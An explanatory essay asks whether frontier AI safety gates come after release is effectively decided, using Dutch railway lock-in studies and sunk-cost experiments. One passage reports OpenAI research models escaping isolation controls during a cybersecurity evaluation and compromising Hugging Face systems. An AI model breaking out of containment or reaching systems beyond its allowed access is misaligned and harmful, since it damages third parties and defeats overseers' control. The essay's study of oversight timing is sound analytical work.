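# Are frontier AI safety gates reached after the release has already been decided?

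## What is a safety gate, and in what ways can it come too late?

A safety gate is a review that an AI model must pass before its developer moves it to the next stage, for example from the research cluster to use by staff, or from staff to the public. The release gate is the last of these reviews, held just before the developer offers the model outside the company. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind review their frontier models this way. Frontier models are the largest and most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and the fear is that one could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could escape its developer's control.

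By the last weeks before a launch, a company has paid for computing power, hired staff, signed up customers and picked a date. A safety review at that point may do little more than record a choice executives made months earlier. This idea comes from research on large railway projects, where scholars found that the real decision to build came years before the formal one.

### From computing contract to release

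Building a frontier model starts with buying computing capacity. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a single training run in 2030 could need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Investment on that scale has to be made long before there is a model to test.

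A safety gate can come even before training. Belfield proposed that developers submit a structured case that a planned training run is acceptably safe, and that regulators might in time grant or refuse permission, as they do for rocket launches. Reviewers would have to rely mostly on forecasts, though, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. For the same reason, governments have used the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for danger.

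The developer then pre-trains the model, adjusting it over months to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The run produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model that staff can test before training ends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, provides for a review at this stage. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, staff choose a checkpoint during development and assess it.

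Post-training turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant or agent. Staff train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. This step matters more than it used to. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often as a result. A review held only before pre-training would therefore miss much of what the finished model can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called it an aspiration for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed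 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Next, staff start to use the model for real work. This internal deployment may come before a public release or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards takes place between stages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When internal deployment begins, the model leaves its sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing.

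Before a public release, the company runs a wider set of safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. This is the conventional place for a gate. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists life-cycle stages based on widely used industry standards, and puts evaluation tenth and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) eleventh. All the training steps come before these tests, and only packaging comes between the tests and deployment.

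### Frameworks, evaluations, system cards and signatures

Developers set the rules for these reviews in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Most of these policies began as voluntary promises, but some now also serve a legal purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and European rules.

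Companies also often rewrite their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. The standard in force when training starts may therefore differ from the one reviewers apply at release.

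An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. At OpenAI, automated tests come first, and staff decide beforehand what score would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If the reviewers want more evidence, they can ask for expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The testers try to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could, for instance by using a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even so, the company treats any one result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people may later find better ways to use it.

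The consequences of a bad result depend on the framework. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company had concluded its Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards.

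The public learns of most of this from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and the reasons for release. Although the card can be good evidence of what a company knew when it approved a model, it is poor evidence of when the company decided to release it.

At OpenAI, the final "go/no-go" decision belongs to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the business, or to someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The executive side appoints the group's members and may decide without them, but the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic involves its board directly in some cases. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, explains that the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of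 trustees, must approve the risk report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much the model adds to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

### The real decision and the formal one

For a model, the formal decision is the signed release approval. The real decision is the earliest moment after which not going ahead is no longer a live option. An invented company with a launch in the autumn shows how far apart they can lie:

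- 12 January: the company reserves computing capacity for training.
- 3 March: its sales staff promise the model to a large customer by 1 October.
- 17 August: employees begin to use the model in their work.
- 14 September: outside testers receive a checkpoint.
- 28 September: the chief executive signs the release approval.
- 1 October: the model goes on sale.

The formal decision was made on 28 September, but the date of the real decision depends on facts that aren't in the calendar. If missing the deadline would have lost the company its biggest customer, and nobody in charge was prepared to accept that, then the real decision was made on 3 March and the signature confirmed it nearly seven months later. But if the contract let the company supply an older model instead, the March promise settled very little, and the real decision may have come in September, possibly with the signature itself.

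The real decision happens at the point of no return, which historians of a project identify afterwards from the evidence. The people involved may not have noticed it at the time.

### What the claim says

The strong form of the claim is that the release gate never changes the outcome. This means that without a review, the company would have shipped the same model on the same day, to the same customers and with the same safeguards. One well-documented case in which a review moved a date or added a safeguard is enough to refute this claim.

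Under the weak form, a gate can change the safeguards, the release date or who gets access, but not whether the model is released. To refute this, one would need to find a model that a company would have released if a safety review had not stopped it. A cancelled release is not enough by itself, because the company may have had other reasons. Any company may drop a model because it is too expensive or not good enough, and Anthropic (2026) has made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, whether or not its policy requires a pause.

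It is also not always clear what counts as the same model, and this affects whether a release was blocked or delayed. Suppose reviewers reject a model, staff retrain it for six weeks, and the company sells the result under the next version number. It is fair to say either that the gate blocked the original trained weights or that it delayed the sale of a system that powerful.

OpenAI's written rules are closer to the weak form. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or different conditions of release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but its Frontier Governance Framework allows deployment once further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The chief executive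 can always refuse a release, but the rules are mostly about how and when to ship.

Gates would still have some use even if the weak form turned out to be true. If the danger is what outsiders could do with a model, reliably blocking dangerous requests may remove most of it, and the model can then go on sale. A gate can also change how staff work before they reach it. Under OpenAI's framework, staff start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If a review then approves the model in an afternoon, it will look like a formality in the records, even though preparing for it may have shaped months of work. Counting the models that reviews turn down will miss that effect, and it is hard to see what simple count would capture it.

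### Late for what?

"Too late" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people do not always say which one they mean.

A review can come after the company has already committed its money, made promises and staked reputations, which is the sense the railway researchers use. The relevant evidence is contracts and their penalty clauses, hiring plans, launch bookings and dated internal messages. How the company behaved when bad news arrived is better evidence, because a commitment that looks firm on paper may be dropped under pressure. For the invented company, the answer depends on what the March contract required it to do.

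A review can also come too late because the danger has already begun, whether or not a sales contract exists. The invented company's employees had worked with the model for six weeks when the chief executive signed. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly involved was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. Even a strict release gate would never have examined it. OpenAI cited the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, as a sign of the growing risk from more capable systems. To show that a review came too late in this way, an investigator needs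 incident reports, monitoring logs and a record of what each model could reach at each stage.

For some dangers, however, any review before release comes too early. Testing before deployment cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave with real users and other software, which is why *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for audits that continue after deployment.

The last way a gate can come too late is by leaving no time to act on what the review finds. The hypothetical testers had two weeks before the signature. The gate came in time if they found a weakness that engineers could cover with a filter in three days, but too late if the repair required six more weeks of training, even if the company had promised the model to nobody and sincerely wanted to know the results. To tell whether a gate left enough time, we need to know how long the testers had, which checkpoint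 they received, how long each kind of repair takes, and whether the released model differed from the one they tested.

Published frameworks can be vague about when evaluations happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for the frequency of its evaluations. The developer's policy promised only to "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training", with no fixed interval and no link to growth in computing power.

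Evidence that a safety gate comes too late in one way is not evidence that it comes too late in another. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that harm can come before any release gate, but not that OpenAI had already committed to a launch, since the main model involved was not going to be launched.

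## How did railway research separate the real decision from the formal one?

*Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examined the Betuweroute, a Dutch freight railway from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany, and HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed line from Amsterdam to Brussels and Paris. The formal decision to build each line came in 1996, but the paper concluded that the real decision had come in 1992, when the government began the official planning procedure.

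Railway researchers were trying to explain why large transport projects cost more than forecast. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports that, in a set of 258 projects from 20 countries, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than estimated at the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. But estimates tend to rise as planning goes on, so the size of an overrun depends on which estimate is compared with the final cost. If politicians had committed themselves before the formal vote, the usual calculation used too late an estimate and made the overrun look too small.

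### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is over-commitment that keeps a poor project or design going when a better alternative exists. Economists had used the word for technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard, which people adopted because of early events, some of them accidental, and later found hard to abandon. The railway study applied it to politicians and institutions.

The researchers define the formal decision as the one made in parliament. Before that decision, politicians can over-commit to the project as a whole, which the study calls lock-in at the decision-making level. Afterwards, they can over-commit to a poor specification, such as a route or a design speed, which is lock-in at the project level. A government could therefore freely choose to build a railway and still lock itself into an expensive way of building it.

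The researchers searched the history of each line for four signs:

- Sunk costs, meaning money or time already spent that nobody can recover. The sign is present if politicians press on although the spending has brought no results.
- A need for justification. Supporters hold to their position despite contrary information and public pressure, because a change of mind would look like an admission of error.
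- Escalating commitment. The evidence for this can be a narrow focus on one outcome, agreements made in advance, strategic behaviour such as quoting a low price, or steps taken for political reasons.
- Inflexibility and closed alternatives. Earlier choices rule out other options, or nobody gives those options a proper look.

Before the formal decision, people have mostly sunk time into a project, and once construction is under way, mostly money. Either can keep them committed, because most people dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Stopping makes the loss certain, while carrying on preserves some chance of success.

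The study sets no threshold for how many signs are enough to show lock-in, and it has no comparison project without lock-in. This is a weakness because any railway with determined supporters will show some of these signs.

Lock-in can affect cost overruns in two ways, which the researchers call "methodology" and "practice". The methodology effect changes the measured overrun without changing what the line costs. For example, a hypothetical line might cost 5 billion euros, after estimates of 2.5 billion when politicians really committed themselves and 4 billion at the formal vote. The overrun is 100% measured from the first estimate and 25% from the second. The practice effect is extra spending, for example because a minister refuses to consider a cheaper route.

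### The Betuweroute

Planners began proposing a new freight line from Rotterdam in the early 1980s because the port had poor rail connections. In 1990 the government put the line, the Betuweroute, about 160 kilometres long, into a national transport plan that had no legal force. The plan described the line as "indicative", so politicians could still drop it. The Dutch railway company then studied only how to build it. The company did not consider alternatives such as moving more freight by barge, making better use of existing track or sharing a connection with Antwerp. The politician who chaired a later commission on the project said the line was on the agenda before anyone had researched the alternatives.

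By 1992 critics were asking whether the country needed the line. The cabinet responded by starting the formal planning procedure while ordering research into whether the project was justified. Cantarelli and colleagues place the point of no return here. They rely heavily on a 2004 parliamentary inquiry, which found that the procedure made the project harder to reverse and that the cabinet had intended this.

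In 1993 the Netherlands signed an agreement with Germany to connect the line to the German network. The government's economic policy bureau found more spare east-west capacity than expected, so the line could have been built in phases, but ministers did not pursue this. The lower chamber approved the project in 1994. A further reconsideration changed nothing, and the formal decision followed in 1996. The line opened in 2007.

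Van Wee, one of the four researchers, later wrote a more personal account in *Incentives and politics* (2022). He writes that supporters first argued that the line would help the economy, then put more weight on the environment after the policy bureau reported in 1993 that the line would probably not be economically viable. Van Wee and others then calculated that it would cut Dutch freight emissions by 2.5% at most, and perhaps not at all. The supporters changed their argument but kept their conclusion, which is a good example of the need for justification. However, van Wee had criticized the project's figures since the 1990s, and he describes his chapter as a structured impression.

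The evidence for lock-in after 1996 is more mixed. The government had assumed that private investors would help to pay. When this proved impossible, the project was too far along to abandon, according to the 2010 study. The study also counts the minister's refusal to build the line underground as a closed alternative. But a steering group had found that option too expensive and too risky, so the refusal seems more like an ordinary judgement than lock-in. The planners also stayed flexible on some points. They left open whether to cross one canal by bridge or tunnel, and they ended up boring the tunnels, which nobody had foreseen at the start.

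### HSL-South

The high-speed line had wide support from the start, so its backers had less to justify. In 1986 ministers from France, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop a network linking Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam. International talks then settled much of what the Dutch parliament might otherwise have debated. Most of the line would use new track, and trains would be able to run at 300 kilometres an hour. The 1990 transport plan made these terms national policy. The Netherlands and Belgium wanted different routes, and they agreed partly because the Dutch minister was keen to publish the plan before she left office.

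The planning procedure reached its first formal stage in 1992. Two years later, the parties forming a new cabinet confirmed both the line and its route in their coalition agreement. Other routes were still officially open for consultation, but they had little chance of being chosen. The formal decision came in 1996. The stretch between Amsterdam and Rotterdam opened in September 2009.

The case for lock-in at the project level is stronger here. The required speed ruled out routes that might have been cheaper, and Cantarelli and colleagues report that none of the arguments for such a high speed proved accurate. The government's detailed reference design left builders little room to find savings. The government had also counted on private investors for half the money, more because the ministry hoped for it than because investors had shown interest.

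Yet public pressure did change the plans. The government rewrote an early version of the transport plan after it was poorly received, and added a stop at Antwerp. On the researchers' account, late objections could alter a railway but not stop it. This corresponds to the weak claim about release gates.

### Working through the percentages

The 2010 study gives each line's final cost and two percentage overruns. Dividing the final cost by one plus the overrun gives the estimate that the overrun was measured against. The 1996 estimate for the Betuweroute, for example, was about 4.14 billion euros (4.663 billion divided by 1.127).

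| | Betuweroute | HSL-South |
|---|---|---|
| Implied estimate, 1992 | €2.83 billion | €1.42 billion |
| Implied estimate, 1996 | €4.14 billion | €3.41 billion |
| Final cost | €4.663 billion | €7.17 billion |
| Overrun from 1992 | 64.6% | 403.67% |
| Overrun from 1996 | 12.7% | 110% |
| Rise in the estimate, 1992 to 1996 | 46% | 140% |

About 71% of the Betuweroute's cost increase since 1992 was already in the estimate by the time of the formal decision, so parliament saw most of it before voting. For HSL-South, the share was only 35%.

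The calculated cost overrun depends heavily on the date of the real decision. Van Wee gives a 1990 estimate of 1.1 billion euros for the Betuweroute. (He prints pound signs, but his conversion from guilders shows that he means euros.) If the real decision came in 1990, the overrun would be about 324%, compared with 64.6% if it came in 1992.

The estimates are also probably not comparable. The 2010 study does not state a price level for any of these sums. A note in the same group's later work seems to refer to these two cases, and it attributes a difference between its figures and the earlier ones to current versus constant prices. This suggests that the percentages in the table include inflation.

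If prices rose by 2.5% a year and the average euro for the Betuweroute was spent in 2002, the 1992 estimate would be worth 3.63 billion euros in 2002 prices, and the 1996 estimate 4.80 billion. The overrun from 1992 would fall from 64.6% to 29%, and the line would have come in about 3% under its 1996 estimate. These assumptions are illustrative, but both overruns would shrink at any plausible rate of inflation. The estimate would still have risen by about a third in real terms between 1992 and 1996.

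Some of the cost increase also came from measures that the early estimate had left out. Van Wee recalls that the original plans for the Betuweroute had hardly any noise barriers, although a 1978 law already limited noise from new lines. The government later added many such measures, some to comply with the law and others to win over towns along the route. He suspects that planners had left them out to keep the first price low, but says he cannot prove it.

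### Does the pattern hold for other projects?

Two years later the same researchers published *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012), which covers a larger group of 78 Dutch roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. This time the costs were at constant 1995 prices and excluded sales tax. The average overrun across all 78 projects was 16.5%. Projects came in under their estimates almost as often as over them, but the overruns averaged 41.3% and the underruns only 13.9%.

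For 37 of the projects, the researchers could also tell when costs had changed, and the increases came mainly before construction. Estimates rose by 19.7% on average between the formal decision and the start of construction. During construction, costs came in 4.5% below the estimate made at its start.

The 19.7% rise came after the formal decision, so it doesn't prove that the real decision was made earlier. Two other findings are more relevant. Estimates rose by 63.4% on average between the first figure and the formal decision, so an earlier baseline would usually give a larger overrun. The researchers also left 24 projects out of the comparison because construction had begun in the same year as the formal decision or before it.

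Nobody can design a railway, buy the land and hire builders in a few months, so much of the preparation for those 24 projects must have come before the vote. The researchers think lock-in is the most likely explanation, though they acknowledge that their way of dating decisions may have contributed. I think this is the study's best evidence that formal approval often comes late. But a government can pay for drawings and still decide not to build, so early preparation doesn't prove that it was already committed.

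The 2012 study used each project's formal decision because the researchers considered it almost impossible to date the real one. The claim that real decisions come years before formal ones therefore still depends on the two original cases.

### Was there really no way back in 1992?

The researchers dated the point of no return by asking, at each step, whether politicians could still have reversed course. The method is sensible, but their answers are inconsistent. They say politicians could have dropped the Betuweroute in 1990 because no formal agreements existed yet. By that test, the turning point would be the 1993 agreement with Germany, a year after the date they chose. For HSL-South, the same test points to an earlier date than theirs, because ministers had made an international agreement in 1986. In one place, the researchers also say that the planning procedure for that line began in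 1986.

Elsewhere the study contradicts its main conclusion by saying that withdrawing from both projects was still possible after the formal decision, because construction had not begun. Perhaps this means that withdrawal was legally possible but politically unthinkable. If so, "no way back" describes how willing politicians were to accept the consequences of stopping, which is much harder to infer from a timeline.

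Van Wee tells a story that also counts against 1992. In 1994 he published an article putting the cost of the Betuweroute at about 4.5 billion, roughly four times the official figure. A ministry official later told him she had not slept for two nights because she feared that politicians would read it and turn against the line. They did not turn against it, but an official close to the project evidently believed it could still fail.

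The researchers then asked the politicians when each of them had felt that there was no way back, but so few replied that the team gave up. For a later study, *Perceived risk of lock-in in the front-end phase of major transportation projects* (2021), Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee invited 154 current and former politicians, and 15 took part. Each ranked 20 statements about the Betuweroute from "disagree most" to "agree most". The researchers grouped people with similar rankings and found four distinct viewpoints.

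Politicians holding three of the four viewpoints agreed that some parties had informally committed themselves before 1996, and those holding the fourth were neutral. But three of the four groups also rejected the statement that supporters' perseverance had left no option but to continue. These politicians mostly remembered an early commitment that they could have broken.

Cantarelli and colleagues concluded that decision-makers do not fully recognise the risk of lock-in. That may be right, and politicians have an obvious reason to deny that their vote was a formality. But the researchers chose the Betuweroute because they already believed lock-in had occurred there, so they could only count a politician who disagreed as unaware of it, not as evidence against it. The sample is also tiny, and one of the four viewpoints rests on two people who ranked the statements in nearly opposite ways. The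 ranking method can show which views exist but not how common they are.

### Which estimate should count?

People had argued about baselines long before the lock-in study. The managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected when researchers measured overruns from the decision to build. They wanted to use a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes and the project companies had taken charge. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003), in *Megaprojects and Risk*, sympathised but kept the earlier baseline, which they described as the accepted international standard.

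The dispute later turned to what causes overruns. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes a field split into two camps. "Evolution theorists" blame changes in a project's scope as it develops, while "psycho strategists", most prominently Flyvbjerg, blame optimism and deception.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 paper on which much of Flyvbjerg's work rests. They argued that "error or lie" was a false choice, given how governments buy large projects. They also objected to measuring overruns against the budget at the decision to build, which they thought could inflate the figures, and preferred the budget when the construction contract was signed.

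Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is fair for judging a contractor. But they were asking whether politicians had good information when choosing to build, and a budget that did not yet exist could not have informed that choice. I find this reply convincing. In a footnote they added that the real decision often comes much earlier, so their figures probably understate the problem. The footnote is not independent support for the lock-in study, because the reply's co-authors include all four people who wrote that study.

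Cost overruns should be measured from the estimate available when people could still refuse the project. If the Dutch parliament could still have refused the Betuweroute in 1996, the overrun was 12.7%. If it was already committed in 1992, the overrun was 64.6%. Historians have to establish the date of the real decision before choosing between these figures, so the larger overrun is not evidence that the decision was made in 1992.

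The two sides argued again in 2019. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the case for blaming overruns on over-optimism rested on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues responded with *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, a paper on how to reduce statistical error.

Flyvbjerg's main argument against honest error is that honest forecasts should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and should improve as forecasters gain experience. In his data, cost forecasts were usually too low and had not improved in 70 years. This is strong evidence against random mistakes, but it does not rule out every innocent explanation, because some honest mistakes push forecasts in one direction. For example, a planner who leaves out costs nobody has thought of yet will usually underestimate the total.

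Early estimates can rise for reasons unrelated to lock-in. The 2012 study points out that a first estimate is only a rough indication, and that planners can price a project better once they have detailed drawings. Estimates also grow when prices rise or towns ask for tunnels. A companion review, *Cost Overruns in Large-scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010), cites earlier work by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who found that changes of scope, inflation and delay could explain between 40% and 90% of overruns. The percentages would be the same even if the Dutch parliament had kept an open mind until 1996, watched the estimate climb from 2.83 to 4.14 billion as planners added noise barriers, and decided that the line was still worth having.

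### When early commitment is a good thing

The lock-in study defines lock-in as bad, so an early commitment that turned out well does not count, which makes it hard to weigh the benefits of committing early. Cantarelli and colleagues do grant that early commitment can force a decision that politicians would otherwise put off, shorten procedures and let work on the land begin sooner. They consider it harmful only when it becomes over-commitment.

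Sometimes it is reasonable to continue a project that no longer pays for itself. The 2021 study calls this "warranted continuation" and gives the example of a project with strategic value that its owner could not get otherwise. The difference is that the people in charge have made a conscious choice and can still change their minds. Defenders of the Betuweroute called it a strategic decision. The study treats this as an excuse, which may well be right given how often the arguments changed. But it does not show that barges or existing track would have served the country better, partly because nobody at the time had properly compared them.

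The 2012 sample also includes only completed projects, because calculating an overrun requires a final cost. It therefore misses projects that a government promised early and then abandoned. Van Wee describes one such case. Dutch politicians gave the northern provinces some kind of early commitment to a fast rail line to Amsterdam. Two cost-benefit analyses found that the costs would far exceed the benefits. Partly because of them, the government decided against the line and gave the north other funding. Supporters later reopened the debate, but nobody had built the line when van Wee wrote.

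## Why do late reviews seldom stop a project?

By the time of a late review, the people in charge have usually spent most of the money. They may carry on out of poor judgment, because they hate to waste what they have spent or still believe an outdated forecast. But carrying on can also make sense, even if starting the project did not, because a nearly finished project costs little to complete.

Reviewers may approve almost everything because they are biased or because they have calculated that approval is the better choice, and the two causes need different remedies. A fresh reviewer might correct a biased judgement, but will reach the same answer if the original calculation was sound.

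### Staw's experiment

Biased persistence is usually called escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action because of what has already gone into it, despite bad news. Much of the research goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Business students played the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose which of its two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others were told that someone else had already chosen. Half the students then read that, five years later, the chosen division was still losing money, and half read that it had recovered. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

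*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) after bad news and 46.0% ($9.2 million) after good news. The tendency was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

Armstrong and his co-authors also point out that Staw's students had no way of knowing what the next dollar would earn in each division, which is what a sound investor would ask. A division that is losing money may be the one that needs investment most. The experiment could therefore show that responsibility changed people's decisions, but not that it made them worse.

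Later researchers have struggled to reproduce Staw's result. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and their 96 participants reinvested only 46%. Armstrong and his colleagues adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 people, participants reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad news and about 55% after good news.

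*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reused Staw's original scenario with a sample 50% larger than his. Participants simply gave more money to the division that was doing better. The study left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, and writing them may have deepened the students' commitment. Still, the sample was large enough that it should have shown an effect of the size Staw reported.

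Other replications have been more favorable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), Martens and Orzen used the stricter methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. Reviews of the wider research also still find that people who have spent more are more likely to persist. The effect of personal responsibility is probably real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to explain why a whole industry's reviews would end in approval.

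### The plane that was 90% finished

The evidence on sunk costs is stronger. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the plane was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last of the budget to finish the plane. Other students were told about the same rival, but their company had $1 million to spend and had not started a plane. Only 10 of these 60 students would have started one.

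Some of the gap between 85% and 17% may reflect good sense. In the first story, the last million finishes a nearly complete plane, while in the second it has to pay for an entire plane, which might be a poor one. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and reran the second story with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But these students had to spend ten times as much to get a plane as those finishing one. Neither comparison holds both the plane's quality and the remaining cost constant.

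Having already invested also made students more hopeful. Those who had invested put their plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among students who had not started. Personal involvement seemed to matter a little. When the story was about "Acme Airlines" rather than the student's own company, 37 of 58 would have finished the plane.

Another of the ten experiments is weaker evidence for the sunk cost effect than it appears. Students imagined having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and then learning that both fell on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, yet 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the larger sunk cost. But when other students imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the same two, 44 of 86 also picked Michigan. They had paid nothing, so the higher price seems to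 have attracted people for some other reason, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality.

In a test with real money, the researchers gave random discounts to people buying $15 season tickets at a university theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had saved $2 and 3.29 for those who had saved $7. There was no significant difference over the last five plays. The sample was only 54 people, and the early difference was just large enough to be statistically significant.

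A newer experiment removes much of the ambiguity by giving people a choice that required no forecast. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. 23% kept the ticket they had earned. About a third of this came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. On that estimate, sunk cost led roughly 15 people in 100 to keep the worse ticket. This is a substantial bias, but most people did not show it.

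### Managers with a failing product

Like students, senior managers often chose to continue a failing project in an experiment by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), even though they make such decisions for a living. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports that between 45% and 100% of them continued with a product launch that had gone badly, depending on the version of the exercise. When the researchers gave the financial information for this decision to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop.

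Two of the same researchers later tried to find the cause. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) gave business students and middle managers a case about a company that could invest $2.5 million to launch an improved truck valve. Two years after the launch, the valve had a much smaller market share than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct. An analyst's report showed that the company would do better to sell the equipment. Unlike Staw's students, the participants had the numbers they needed to make a sound choice, but 68 of 130 still kept the valve.

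Some participants had made the launch decision, with a promise of rapid promotion if it succeeded. The others had only given their boss an anonymous opinion and spent the two years on an unrelated project. Those who had made the decision were more likely to continue, but involvement no longer had a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for what each participant now believed about the valve. People continued mainly because they had started with a favourable view and did not revise it enough. A reviewer who never approved a project can therefore still be biased towards it because they believed an early forecast.

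In a real company, a manager may also have good personal reasons to keep a bad project alive. Umphres (2020) ran experiments with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers as more competent, warmer and more confident if they put more money in after an earlier investment. With no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, argue that bonuses can have a similar effect even when nobody misjudges anything. If a company rewards success, managers press on with products that few people will buy. If it also rewards them for stopping, they have less reason to make a product succeed, so the company must either pay even more for success or accept some bad products.

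### Gates without teeth

Companies have tried to solve this problem with formal reviews. The best-known system is stage-gate, which the management scholar Robert Cooper developed in the 1980s. It divides a project into stages, where a team does the work, and gates, where senior people from several departments decide whether to fund the next stage. Stage-Gate International's *What is the Stage-Gate® Discovery-to-Launch Process?* calls these "Go/Kill decisions". The gatekeepers consider whether the product is technically feasible, whether it will sell, and whether the company is ready to make it. The aim is to learn from a small investment before deciding whether to spend more.

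Cooper complained that weak projects survive many of these gates even though the gatekeepers meet. A guide from the Product Development Institute therefore recommends gates where weak projects "really are killed". In *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’*, McKinsey consultants write that people come to see gate meetings as formalities and that companies rarely delay or halt funding at them. Both organisations sell advice on running gates, so they have an interest in describing other people's gates as weak.

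Data on how often gates end projects are scarce, and the figures differ. According to *New product success factors*, companies stop most new product projects before they reach the market, but New Equipment Digest, a trade publication, cites a 1997 study of the telephone industry in which companies cancelled nearly 20% of their projects. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a project, since a company that counts every early idea will record far more cancellations.

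More usefully, the telephone study found that the best fifth of companies cancelled projects early, while the rest cancelled them after detailed design and engineering. So late cancellation happens, and it was not very rare in that industry. Many companies cancelled late because they were slow to find out what was wrong with their projects.

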